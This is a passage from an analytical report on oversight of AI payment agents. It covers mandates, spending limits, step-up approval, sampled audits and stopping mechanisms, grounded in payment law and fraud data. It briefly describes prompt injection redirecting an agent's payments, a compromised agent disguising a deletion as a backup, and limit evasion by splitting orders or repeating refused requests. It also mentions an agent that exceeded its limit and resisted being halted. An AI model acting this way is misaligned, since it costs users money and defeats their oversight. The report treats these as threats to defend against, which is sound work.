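Courts could fit an AI agent into this scheme in several ways. They might treat the agent as the consumer's tool, so that she made the transfer herself. They might decide that she gave access to the company that provides the agent, and because the company is an organisation, the exception makes her liable. Or they might decide that no "person" initiated the transfer, so it does not meet the definition of an unauthorised one. A buyer whose agent exceeds its instructions seems to lose on all three readings, although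 a court might try to avoid that result.

The outcome is much less clear when an outsider hijacks the agent. Suppose a prompt injection makes it send $400 from a customer's account to a stranger. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, in answers updated in 2021, explain that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing her account details has not "furnished" access, and that the bank may not hold her negligence against her. But this fraudster tricked the agent, to which the customer had willingly given access. She would argue that the stranger initiated the transfer, and the bank would argue that the agent did. *AI in banking*, by Backbase, which sells software to banks, calls the treatment of AI agents under Regulation E unresolved.

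Under the exception, a principal whose agent stops obeying her can at least tell the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised. She then has a good argument that the bank must bear the loss from any later transfers, which she would not have if she told only the agent.

Regulation E also lets consumers authorise regular payments, such as a monthly bill, in advance and stop one by giving the bank three business days' notice. A purchase set to go through when a price falls does not recur at regular intervals, so this right to stop payment would not apply.

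### European law, now and from 2028

The current EU law on payments is *Directive (EU) 2015/2366*, known as PSD2. Article 73 requires the payer's bank to refund an unauthorised payment immediately. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. PSD2 defines strong customer authentication as checking identity with at least two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint. If a bank does not require it, the payer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently, which gives banks a reason to keep a human step in the process.

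The EU is close to replacing these rules with the Payment Services Regulation. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and that Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), dated 19 November, also describes the text as awaiting Parliament's adoption. If the regulation is published in the first quarter of 2027, the main refund rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. The details below come from the Council's April text, and the final wording may differ.

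In a dispute, the bank would have to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a successful authentication would not necessarily be enough. By the same logic, a valid signature on a mandate should not automatically settle the dispute, although a bank could fairly present it as strong evidence. The text also treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. This would cover a payment that a thief signed with the buyer's stolen key. The rule would be harder to apply to the $80 camera, because the user signed the higher limit herself.

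If someone steals the customer's card or login details, she might have to bear up to €50 of the loss, but she would bear all of it if she had been grossly negligent. The text's example of gross negligence is keeping payment credentials beside the card, where others can easily find them. Letting an agent store a card number and a password together in an unprotected file is similar. Whether courts would agree may depend on what the agent's provider told her, since the text lists clear and specific warnings from a payment provider among the relevant circumstances.

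A customer could also claim back the full amount of a payment she had authorised, within eight weeks, if the seller initiated it, her authorisation did not specify the exact amount, and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. An open mandate does not specify the exact amount. The $80 buyer could argue that she expected to pay at most $50, but the bank would reply that she had signed for $80. The rule does not help the owner of the dummy camera, who received the wrong product but paid a reasonable amount, $45.

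The customer could withdraw consent until the payment becomes irrevocable, and if she withdrew it for a series of payments, every later one would count as unauthorised. This rule would give legal force to cancellation, which AP2 does not provide for. Banks would also have to offer customers a limit per payment or per period and refuse orders above it. By default, an increase made online would take effect only after four hours, so an agent that persuaded a customer to raise her limit could not spend up to the new limit at once.

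Protection against deception would remain narrow. If a fraudster impersonates a customer's bank, the bank must refund her if she promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. The Paypers notes that this right does not cover investment or romance scams. As worded, it also would not cover a fake shop that deceived an agent.

It is also unclear how European law classifies the agent's provider. PSD2 regulates payment initiation services, which it describes as a software bridge between a shop's website and the payer's online bank. A company whose agent orders transfers from customers' accounts looks rather like a provider of such a service. The new text would forbid such a company to change the amount or the payee. In a dispute, the company would have to prove that the customer had authorised the payment, but only for its own part in the transaction. A company whose agent only passes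 a card token to a shop may have neither duty.

### Contracts that no person has read

Even if a bank returns the money, the buyer may still owe it to the seller under their contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every U.S. state has adopted, software acting as the two parties' "electronic agents" can form such a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

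Both laws were written for simpler programs, such as a website that accepts orders. The 1999 act's drafters wrote in their comments that software might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. The act lets a person undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with another party's software, if the software gave her no chance to correct them and she returns what she received. This may help her if she types 11 cameras instead of 1 into Larkfield's order form, but it does not clearly help if her own agent makes the mistake.

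The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, addresses this kind of mistake. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. If the buyer's agent ordered 1,000 cameras for delivery to a small flat, Larkfield ought to suspect an error and could not hold her to the order. She would be bound by an order for one dummy camera, because it looks normal. The model law applies only in countries that enact it.

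These rules mostly divide the loss among the buyer, her bank and the seller. They do not settle when the company that built or ran the agent must pay for the agent's mistake. That depends on the company's terms of service and on general law about negligence and defective products, which courts have hardly begun to apply to AI agents that buy things.

### Whether approval makes a person answerable

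Some people defend per-transaction approval on the ground that somebody must be answerable for each act, and a machine cannot be, because it cannot owe anyone an apology or pay compensation. If a named person approved a flight booking, the company at least knows whom to ask about it.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, challenges the assumption behind this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that a human operator in an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on the information they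 could see and received much of the blame.

Per-transaction approval can put people in the same position. The volunteer who approves the ordinary-looking file report.csv is on record as having approved the leak, but nothing on the screen showed that the file contained raw invoices, so she had no fair chance to prevent it. A user reviewing a coding agent's fiftieth request is in a slightly better position because the dangerous command is visible, but the system's designers could have predicted that she would miss it.

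Elish's argument applies to some approvals more than others. The camera buyer who sees one finished order, with a picture and a price, has real control over it. If she approves a camera that plainly takes film, it is fair to expect her to bear some of the cost. An approval justifies holding a person responsible to the extent that they could recognise the problem and refuse without losing the use of the system.

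Replacing approvals with a signed mandate still leaves the user open to blame. The user who signed for $80 after two AI agents had failed to warn her may take the blame for both. A company could even find a mandate more convenient than repeated approvals, because one careless signature covers every purchase that follows.

Even if no person approves each purchase, the company that provides the agent could take responsibility by promising to refund purchases that fall within the mandate but clearly contradict the customer's request. If one order in a hundred were wrong and each cost at most $50, refunds would cost the company at most 50 cents per order on average, before the cost of handling false claims. The promise would also give the company a financial reason to improve the agent. The company would need reserves in case one faulty update caused wrong orders for all its customers at once,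 and it could hardly make the same promise for an agent that buys $40,000 parts without charging a lot for it.

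## When removing approval is defensible

A principal needs safeguards in place before they stop approving transactions one by one. The table lists eight and applies each to the buyer who lets her agent buy one camera for at most $50.

| Condition | In the camera purchase | What can make up for its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent to the mandate | She has read the limits and knows that nobody will ask her again | Nothing |
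| Limits a program can test | A maximum price, a product number, a shop and a date | Nothing, though a model approver can add refusals |
| A verifier the agent cannot influence | Her bank compares the price with her limit | Nothing |
| A shared total | Her bank refuses a second order under the same mandate | Money held in escrow |
| Bounded and recoverable loss | She can lose at most $50, and Larkfield may take returns | A small enough bound can replace recovery |
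| Withdrawal that works in time | She can cancel at the bank before the agent orders | A short expiry time, or a very small loss |
| Measured residual error | The provider knows how often such orders go wrong | A total she is willing to lose entirely |
| Someone answerable | The provider or the shop has promised to put mistakes right | The buyer herself, if only she can lose |

Nothing can substitute for a user's consent, even when an agent buys her the perfect camera, because the agent is spending her money. A provider cannot infer that consent from habit. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may be approving out of fatigue.

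A fixed limit gives little protection unless something outside the agent enforces it. Summer Yue gave OpenClaw a clear limit, but only OpenClaw itself could enforce it. An outside verifier is not enough if it relies on information from the agent, as a credential provider does when it accepts fraud signals that the shopping agent wrote. A shared total is necessary whenever an agent could use a mandate more than once, including a mandate meant for a single purchase if no one records its use.

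A small possible loss, a good chance of a refund, the ability to withdraw and a low measured error rate can partly make up for one another. A developer who gives an agent $10 for data, and would not much mind losing it, can do without the other three. For larger sums, she needs more of them. But a right to a refund cannot replace a limit on the loss, because refunds take time and the buyer may need the money for rent. A low error rate is an even weaker substitute, because it describes past transactions and an update to the agent can quickly change it.

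The buyer can take responsibility for the result herself if only she stands to lose and she knew that when she signed. If someone else could bear the loss, a person or company that can afford to pay for it must have accepted responsibility.

### Card payments that skip a check

Card payments offer a partial test of these conditions, because banks already let many of them through without a step they once required. A chapter of European law called *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* exempts small payments from the full two-element identity check.

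| Type of payment | Most for one payment | Most in total since the last full check | Or most payments since the last full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 | 5 |
| Remote, such as online | €30 | €100 | 5 |

The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that a bank may enforce either of the running limits, the total or the number of payments, and need not enforce both. If the bank only counts payments, a thief with a stolen card could tap five times for €50 each and take €250 before anyone asked for a PIN. The bank may ask sooner if it suspects fraud.

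A joint report by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) shows how much fraud occurred in card payments that skipped the full check. The bank is liable for this fraud. The figures are shares of the value paid, mostly for the second half of 2024.

| Card payments | Share of value that was fraudulent |
|---|---|
| Contactless in a shop, small amounts | 0.00%, rounded |
| Remote, small amounts | 0.11% |
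| Remote, started by a merchant under an earlier mandate | 0.12% |
| Remote, recurring | 0.13% |
| All card payments, with or without the check, whole of 2024 | 0.033% |

Small remote payments had over three times the fraud rate of card payments as a whole, while small contactless payments had almost no fraud. The limits on the two types are similar, so they cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a thief needs the physical card to tap it in a shop but can try thousands of stolen card numbers online. An AI agent's purchases are remote, so the low contactless rate is poor evidence that they would be safe without approval.

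Contactless payment also removes only the PIN. The cardholder still approves each transaction, because she sees the price and taps the card herself. Payments that merchants start are closer to an agent's purchases under an open mandate, because the customer confirms her identity when she sets up the mandate and is absent when the merchant charges her. The fraud rate for these payments was nearly four times the overall rate. But remote payments attract more fraud anyway, so this does not prove that a fresh check each time would have prevented the fraud.

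Some evidence also supports standing mandates. In the UK, variable recurring payments let a company collect money from a customer's bank account within limits the customer approved once. Open Banking (2026), the body that oversees the system, reports less fraud in these payments than in single immediate payments. But this may be because many of them only move money between accounts that the same customer owns.

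### Britain without a fixed cap

The UK now lets banks rely on fraud controls instead of fixed limits for contactless cards. Until March 2026, a cardholder could spend at most £100 per tap and had to enter a PIN after £300 or five taps. On 19 March, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), removed these limits, as Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* explains that banks with strong fraud controls may now set their own limits but must still refund customers for unauthorised fraud.

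The new arrangement gives more weight to measured error. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says banks should monitor their fraud rate for contactless payments in shops and consider letting each customer set their own limit. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from the banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), shows that contactless fraud came to £46.8 million in 2025, 8% more than the year before. If banks raise their limits, fraud in later years can be compared with that figure. Most banks have not raised them so far, and UK Finance still gives the limits as £100 a payment and a total of £300 before a PIN is required.

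Of the members of the public who responded to the FCA's consultation, 84% opposed the change (Financial Institutions News, 2025). People who answer consultations are not a random sample, and many of these respondents assumed that banks would raise the limits. Their opposition is still a reason to let each customer choose her own limit, as many British banks already do. The average contactless payment is £17, compared with £93 for chip and PIN (Credit Connect, *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone*), so a cap much lower than £100 would suit many people.

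### India's notice before each payment

India lets merchants collect recurring payments, such as subscriptions, without the customer approving each one, but the customer receives notice before each payment. The current rules, in the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), took effect on 21 April.

A customer registers a mandate with an extra identity check, such as a one-time code. The mandate has an end date. If the amount can vary, she can set a maximum for each payment. The first payment also needs an extra check, which she can combine with the one at registration. Later payments of up to 15,000 rupees, less than $200, need no extra check. The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills.

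At least 24 hours before each payment, the company that issued her card or account must tell her the merchant, the amount, the time and the reason. She can then refuse that payment or cancel the whole mandate. If she does nothing, the payment goes ahead, and she receives a second message explaining how to complain.

These rules satisfy most of the eight conditions. The customer agrees to the mandate, and ordinary code can test the amount. The issuer is independent of the merchant and must offer the ways to refuse and withdraw. Withdrawal also requires the extra identity check, which would stop a misled agent from cancelling its owner's insurance.

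The main gap is that no single limit covers all of a customer's mandates. A customer with five mandates could lose 75,000 rupees in a day without a further identity check. Any limits she has set elsewhere would not help, because the rules exempt these payments from them. The rules also include no fraud figures, so they are better evidence that such a system is practical than that it is safe.

A day's notice would suit an agent that orders groceries or renews a subscription, but not the camera buyer if the price might go back up within hours. The Reserve Bank similarly exempts automatic top-ups of road-toll tags and travel cards from advance notice. Notices can also become routine, as approvals do.

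### When a human review pays for itself

Even with all eight conditions in place, it may be worth having a person review some transactions. Let p be the share of transactions that are bad and L the loss from each bad one that gets through, after any refund. If the machine misses a share m of the bad ones, the average loss per transaction is p × m × L. Now add a person who catches some of the bad transactions that the machine misses. If these make up a share d of all bad transactions, the average loss falls to p × (m − d) × L. The review saves the difference, so it pays for itself when that saving exceeds c, the cost of one review:

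p × L × d > c

The best available figure for d comes from Anthropic's study of coding commands, in which testers refused 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode had let through. That makes d about 0.57%. Suppose that one transaction in 10,000 is bad and that a review takes ten seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour, or about 8.3 cents. Both p and the wage are assumptions. The review then pays only if

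L > 0.0833 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.0057), or about $146,000

Those testers mostly clicked through. A careful reviewer might spend 33 seconds per decision, about as long as volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took with the clearest prompt. At the same wage, that costs 27.5 cents. Suppose she catches half of the 11% of dangerous commands that the machine missed, so that d is 5.5%. Her review is then worth its cost when a bad transaction would lose more than about $50,000, even though it costs more than three times as much as the testers' review. This threshold depends heavily on how common bad transactions are.

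| Share of transactions that are bad (assumed) | Ten-second review pays above | Careful review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,460 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,600 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $146,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.46 million | $500,000 |

These thresholds are rough. The $146,000 figure is based on just six commands, so allowing for chance alone, it could be anywhere from about $67,000 to $400,000. The catch rates also come from coding commands, and no one has measured them for purchases.

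The testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% belongs in the formula only if there is no machine check. With a machine check, using that rate would wrongly lower the threshold from $146,000 to about $6,100.

Mistaken refusals can also add to the cost of a review. Volunteers who saw the clearest prompt still refused about 14% of harmless requests. If each of these refusals cost $1 in delay or a missed bargain, the average cost of a careful review would rise from 27.5 to about 42 cents, and its threshold from $50,000 to about $76,000.

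A good trigger for step-up approval raises p among the transactions a person sees, which lowers the threshold. Suppose a rule selects one transaction in a hundred, and these include half of the bad ones. Then one in 200 of the selected transactions is bad, compared with one in 10,000 of all transactions. If the careful reviewer catches the same share of the bad transactions she sees, her review is worth its cost when the potential loss exceeds $1,000.

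### What the average leaves out

The formula treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000 and a one-in-10-million chance of losing $50 million as equally bad, since both average $5 per transaction. That might be right for a large bank, but a company with $1 million in cash could survive only the first loss. Its past records may not help, because a loss rare enough to ruin a company has probably not happened to it yet. Knight Capital had never had a loss like the $460 million it lost in one morning. A principal should therefore first cap total losses at an amount she could survive, and use the formula only for transactions within that limit.

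Attackers can also change p once they learn the rule. If a company reviews only payments above $50,000, a thief will ask for $49,900, perhaps several times. Something like this has happened with British cards. UK Finance reports that the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, and credits one-time codes and similar checks for the drop. But criminals responded by defrauding more people. In 2025, card fraud losses were 11% below their 2018 peak, while the number of cases was 44% higher. Criminals may also aim for exemptions, which could explain the high fraud rates the ECB reports for remote payments that skip the full check. A shared total makes repeated small thefts less profitable. Reviewing a few transactions below the threshold at random also helps, because an attacker then cannot be sure of avoiding a reviewer.

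The principal may leave other people's losses out of L. If an agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the supplier may lose more than the company that runs the agent. Including the supplier's loss in L corrects the calculation, but the company still may not be entitled to take the risk, because the supplier never agreed to bear it so that the company could save 27.5 cents on a review. A company that exposes outsiders to losses should get their consent where possible and otherwise be ready to compensate them.

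For a new agent, nobody knows p. To be 95% confident that fewer than one transaction in 10,000 is bad, a company would have to check about 30,000 transactions and find no bad ones. At 33 seconds each, that would take 275 hours and cost $8,250. This assumes that the reviewers notice every bad transaction and that the agent stays the same. After an update, the company could not be sure that the result still applied.

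No estimate is necessary when L is below c, because a review would cost more than it could save even if every transaction were bad and the reviewer caught all of them. In other cases, the principal can solve the formula for p and ask whether the agent is likely to make mistakes more often than that rate.

### Six hard cases

For four of the six cases, the table gives the share of bad transactions above which a review saves more than it costs. It assumes that d is one half, much higher than in the coding study, because fixed rules cannot detect most of these mistakes and a knowledgeable person often can. The losses and review costs are also assumptions.

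| Transaction | Loss if it is wrong | Cost of a review | Review pays if more than this share is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-cent data purchase | 1 cent | 8.3 cents | Never |
| Weekly groceries | $4 for an unwanted item | 27.5 cents | 1 basket in 7 |
| Non-refundable flight | $600 | 27.5 cents | 1 booking in 1,100 |
| $40,000 part | $40,000 | $30 for half an hour of an engineer's time | 1 order in 670 |

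The one-cent data purchase is the clearest case for removing approval. Reviewing 1,000 queries one by one would cost about $83, while the queries themselves cost $10. The developer should instead approve the $10 budget and have a counter outside the agent enforce it. False data could do more than a cent's worth of damage, for instance if the agent used it to decide on a large order of shares. But a person approving the data purchase would not see the error, so a person should review the share order.

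**The weekly groceries** are a borderline case. Reviewing every basket is justified if the agent gets one in five slightly wrong, but not if it gets one in ten wrong. Advance notice, as in India, is a good compromise. The shop sends the customer the basket a day ahead and delivers it unless she changes something, so she can review it only when she has time. She also needs a fixed list of shops and a weekly limit. If someone in the household has a severe nut allergy, a mistake could do far more than $4 of harm. The customer should then set a rule that excludes products with nuts, and the household should still read the labels before eating anything, as it would if a person had done the shopping.

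**The non-refundable flight** should still require the traveller's approval. She knows which week she is free, while a machine may have only the agent's reading of her dates, which could be wrong. Half a minute of her time is worth spending on the review unless the agent gets fewer than one booking in 1,100 wrong. The fare may also rise while the agent waits for her answer. A 5% chance of a $40 increase adds $2 to the cost of the review, which is then worthwhile only if more than about one booking in 130 is wrong. A short hold on the fare would avoid that added cost. She could also enter her dates on a trusted surface herself, so that ordinary code could reject a flight in the wrong week. If the fare were refundable for a few days, notifying her after the booking could be enough.

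**The $40,000 part** needs a person's approval, and that person must be able to read the specification. A purchasing clerk who sees only the supplier's name and the price would add almost nothing to the machine's check. The coding study's figures are misleading here. With those figures and one bad order in 10,000, even a careful review is worth its cost only above $50,000, so the company would skip it. But a wrong part that stops production costs the company more than the part's price, and misreading a specification is probably much more common than one in 10,000.

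For **a transfer to a new payee**, the share of bad transactions depends on what fraudsters are trying that month. Human approval alone offers less protection than it seems to. UK Finance reports that British customers lost £576.4 million in 2025 through payments that fraudsters had tricked them into approving, and got back £354.3 million. About three quarters of the losses went to the payee the customer had chosen, who was dishonest. In the EU, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, according to the ECB.

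Suppose a fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails an agent new bank details for a $2,000 invoice. If the approval screen shows the supplier's name and the right amount, the principal will probably approve the payment. She would be much more likely to discover the fraud if she called the supplier on a number she already had. The bank can also compare the supplier's name with the name on the account. A first payment to a new payee should therefore require approval from a person who has checked the details independently of the agent.

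Later payments to the same account can go through without approval, up to a limit. Similarly, European law already lets customers add a payee to a trusted list with a full identity check and then skip the check for later payments. The fraud rate for bank transfers under this exemption is very low, though higher than the 0.001% for bank transfers in general. A limit on the total paid to each new payee would also help, because UK Finance notes that investment scammers often ask for small payments first and larger ones later.

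**The release of a medical record** has no price to enter in the formula. If a clinic's agent sends a patient's psychiatric notes to the wrong specialist, the clinic can ask for them back, but it cannot undo the disclosure. The patient bears the harm, even though it is the clinic that saves time by removing approval. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues were also stricter about sensitive data than about low-risk access.

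The clinic can still automate part of the work. If the patient has signed a release for one blood test result to go to one named doctor, a program can check the result and recipient in the outgoing message against the release, and a second approval by staff would add little. But if the agent has to decide which pages of her history are relevant, someone who understands them should read what it has selected. The reviewer needs to see the pages, the recipient and what the patient agreed to share. A yes-or-no prompt would not be enough, given how readily people in Yan's study let the assistant read private messages.

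## Human oversight that remains

A customer who lets her agent order household supplies without asking her still has to oversee it. The table shows her remaining tasks, with suggested timings, for limits of $50 per order and $200 per week.

| Task | What she does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Set and renew the mandate | Chooses the shops, the limits and an end date | Every three months |
| Decide exceptions | Approves or refuses a $70 order that her limit would block | When one comes up |
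| Audit past orders | Compares some deliveries with what the household needed | Once a month |
| Watch the total | Reads an alert from her bank when the week's spending reaches $150 | When the alert arrives |
| Stop the agent | Cancels the mandate at her bank | When something looks wrong |
| Approve changes | Reads what will be different under new limits or a new version of the agent | Before the change takes effect |

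Renewing a mandate is useful only if she reconsiders it. The renewal screen could show what the agent spent in the last three months and which limits it never came near. If no order went above $30, she could lower the $50 limit and the agent could still place the same orders.

Companies can divide these tasks among their staff. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos uses an agent to handle its employees' IT requests. Dayos sorts the requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them later. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which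 an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but a reset can have consequences that changing the password again won't undo. If the agent resets an employee's password for an impostor, the impostor can copy the employee's files before anyone notices. People who sort transactions by reversibility need to consider what someone could do with the result, as well as whether they can undo the action itself.

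### When the agent should ask

Under step-up approval, a person reviews only the transactions that meet a trigger. IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own triggers, such as an amount above which the agent must ask.

IMDA counts payments and sent messages as irreversible, so a developer who took its list literally would have to approve every three-cent query. A trigger that covers all spending restores per-transaction approval, as the many "ask" rules in Yan's study did. It is better to ask about a payment only if it is both hard to reverse and either large or the first to that payee.

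For the household supplies, sensible triggers would be a new shop, a new delivery address, or a price more than twice what the customer last paid. The agent should also ask once the weekly total passes $150, because otherwise it could avoid a limit on single orders by splitting a large purchase into small ones. Ordinary code outside the agent has to test these triggers, for the same reasons it has to test the limits in a mandate.

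European banks already use triggers of this kind. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip the full identity check for an online payment it judges low-risk. The amount must be below a ceiling, and the bank's fraud rate for that type of payment must be no higher than a reference rate. The bank's software must also find no malware, no known fraud pattern, no unusual spending, and nothing suspicious about the payer's device or either party's location.

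The condition on fraud rates is worth copying for agents, because a company would lose the right to skip approvals if its fraud rate rose. The checks on device and location would be less useful. A hijacked agent may keep running on the same computer, so its device and location would look normal.

As with a list of trusted payees, the regulation requires a full check when a customer sets up a series of equal payments to one payee, but lets the bank skip the check for later payments. The customer can therefore focus on decisions that grant more authority. That is also a good principle for AI agents.

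### Making the approval worth having

A well-chosen trigger for human approval achieves little if the person approves requests without checking them. IMDA advises keeping requests short and stating the risk clearly, instead of showing long logs. Hossain and colleagues' results support most of this advice, but a full log also reduced unsafe approvals in their study. Reviewers should therefore at least be able to open one.

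The Chinese technology company Tencent adds plain-language explanations to the commands that its coding agent, CodeBuddy, proposes to run. IMDA's example is a long database command with the explanation that it makes a compressed backup and leaves the original unchanged. This would help someone who cannot read the command. However, the explanation is written in the first person, as if by the agent, and an attacker who controlled the agent could make it describe a deletion as a backup. For the riskiest commands, ordinary code rather than the agent should produce at least the part of the screen that identifies what will change.

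The reviewer also needs options beyond yes and no. IMDA suggests letting people edit an agent's plan before it starts and, for high-risk actions, requiring a written reason for the decision. The 39% rejection rate among Claude Code users suggests that editing suits plans particularly well. Requiring a written reason makes it harder to approve by reflex, though a tired reviewer can still enter the same stock phrase every time.

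When the human supervisor is unreachable, the agent's request should be refused by default, as IMDA recommends. The software that delivers requests also needs to limit how many the agent sends, so that it cannot keep repeating a refused request until the person gives in.

To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Neither figure is enough by itself. A reviewer who refuses almost nothing may be careless, or may be supervising a very good agent. A company can tell the difference by planting harmless test requests that a careful person ought to refuse. If a reviewer refuses 15 of 20, her estimated catch rate is 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The planted requests may also keep her more alert, but lead to more mistaken refusals.

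### Tying an approval to one payment

Suppose the camera buyer approves a $45 payment to Larkfield, and a compromised agent then uses her approval to send $400 to someone else. European payment rules prevent this with dynamic linking, which ties an approval to an exact amount and payee.

Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee. When she confirms her identity, the bank's system generates an authentication code specific to that amount and payee. The bank may accept the code only once, and the code becomes invalid if either detail changes. The bank must also protect the information on the approval screen, because a correct code does little to protect a payer who saw a false amount.

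Dynamic linking covers the amount and payee but not the goods, so both would still match if the agent replaced the camera with a dummy at the same price from the same shop. AP2's closed mandates are stricter because they contain the hash of the whole order.

The regulation also lets a payer approve several online payments at once. The code must then match the total amount and the specified payees. The household customer could use this to approve four orders, totalling $180, from four named shops. But as the rule is worded, the code does not have to specify how much each shop receives, so her screen should also show the separate amounts and her bank should record them.

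An open mandate does not easily fit the dynamic linking rule, because when the buyer signs on Tuesday, nobody knows whether the agent will pay Larkfield or Odell, or how much. The rule is a better model for a step-up approval, where the payee and amount are already known.

The same idea applies to emails and deletions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) proposes a general criterion: an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly what executes.

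### Auditing a sample

A company can check its agent's past transactions without reading all of them. Suppose it draws 299 at random, and a reviewer finds no fault in any. If 1% of all transactions were faulty, the chance of drawing 299 good ones would be

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, or just under 5%

If a company reviews a random sample of at least 299 transactions and finds no faults, it can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, a sample that size would contain no faults less than 5% of the time. Reviewing 299 transactions at 33 seconds each takes about 2 hours 45 minutes and costs about $82 at $30 an hour.

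If the reviewer finds one fault, the company can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%. To claim a rate below 1% despite that fault, it would have had to plan a sample of 473 and find no more than one fault in it. It cannot discard the first sample and keep drawing new ones until one has no faults, because an agent with a 1% fault rate would eventually produce a faultless sample by luck.

If the reviewer notices only half of the faults, a clean sample shows that the fault rate is below 2%, not 1%. To judge whether an order was right, she needs to compare it with the original request and, where possible, with what arrived. Reviewers at Dayos see the agent's recorded reasoning, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did.

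The sample must come from a complete list that the agent cannot edit. In Ganesan's design, the authenticator that signs an agent's requests also keeps a signed record of each one, including those it refuses. Each entry contains a hash that links it to the one before, so deleting one leaves a detectable gap. An administrator could still switch off the authenticator. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, do not pass through it, so an auditor would have to sample those from another record.

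#### Rare disasters

An audit sample with no errors cannot rule out a rare, very large loss. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 transactions a month, and one, on average, loses $1 million. A sample of 299 has about a 0.3% chance of including that transaction. The audit would almost certainly find nothing wrong, even though the agent lost an average of $10 per transaction.

Even a true fault rate just below 1% would mean nearly 1,000 faulty transactions a month, and the rate does not measure how much each one costs. A sample of last month's transactions also cannot detect an attack that someone invents next month.

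A company can do better by reviewing every transaction above a certain size and sampling the rest. But a small transaction can still cause a large loss. A wrong $20 part can stop a factory, and a harmful email costs nothing to send. The company has to prevent such losses by limiting what the agent can access, because an auditor would find them only after they had happened.

### Stopping an agent in time

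Watching totals is useful only if someone can act on them before the loss becomes too large. Suppose an agent goes wrong while making 60 transactions a minute at $20 each, and its owner stops it after 30 minutes. The amount exposed is

60 × $20 × 30 = $36,000

Refunds may reduce the final loss, but the owner cannot count on them when she sets the limit. She should instead start with the most she is willing to lose, B, and the time people need to stop the agent, t. The agent's spending rate must then satisfy

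spending per minute ≤ B ÷ t

If she can afford to lose $3,000 and needs 30 minutes to stop the agent, its spending limit should be $100 a minute, which allows five $20 transactions instead of 60. If the work requires 60 transactions a minute, she would have to stop the agent within two and a half minutes. Few people could do that reliably, so software would have to stop it.

The response time includes noticing the problem, reaching someone with the authority to act, deciding, and waiting for the stop to take effect. The owner can measure it in practice runs and should use a slow result, not the average, because an agent is as likely to fail on a holiday, when people are harder to reach, as when they are already discussing it.

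A cap of $3,000 over any 30 consecutive minutes gives the same protection as a limit of $100 a minute, and lets the agent spend quickly for a short time. But under either limit, an agent could spend $48,000 if nobody responded for eight hours overnight. It also needs a cap on total spending since a person last checked it. When it reaches that cap, it pauses until someone lets it continue.

The mechanism for stopping an agent has to work outside the agent, as Summer Yue's attempts to halt OpenClaw showed. The bank can refuse new payment requests, and a gateway can block the agent's access to other tools. In Ganesan's design, an administrator can revoke a credential, and a company's login system can send a signal that destroys the agent's keys.

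IMDA suggests reviewing minor alerts at a scheduled time, but halting the agent for serious ones until a person has assessed them. Halting before diagnosing the problem would have mattered at Knight Capital, which lost an average of over $10 million a minute while its staff searched for the cause.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. A travel-booking agent might have paid for an outbound flight but not the return, and a payroll agent might have paid only half the staff. Whoever designs the stop should decide which tasks the agent may finish, which it should reverse, and who receives a list of the rest.

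### Changes to the rules and the checks

One change to a rule or a model can affect every later transaction, so it deserves more attention than a single purchase. IMDA recommends a review when a company updates a model or changes a tool, when the agent's performance gets worse, and when the business or the law changes.

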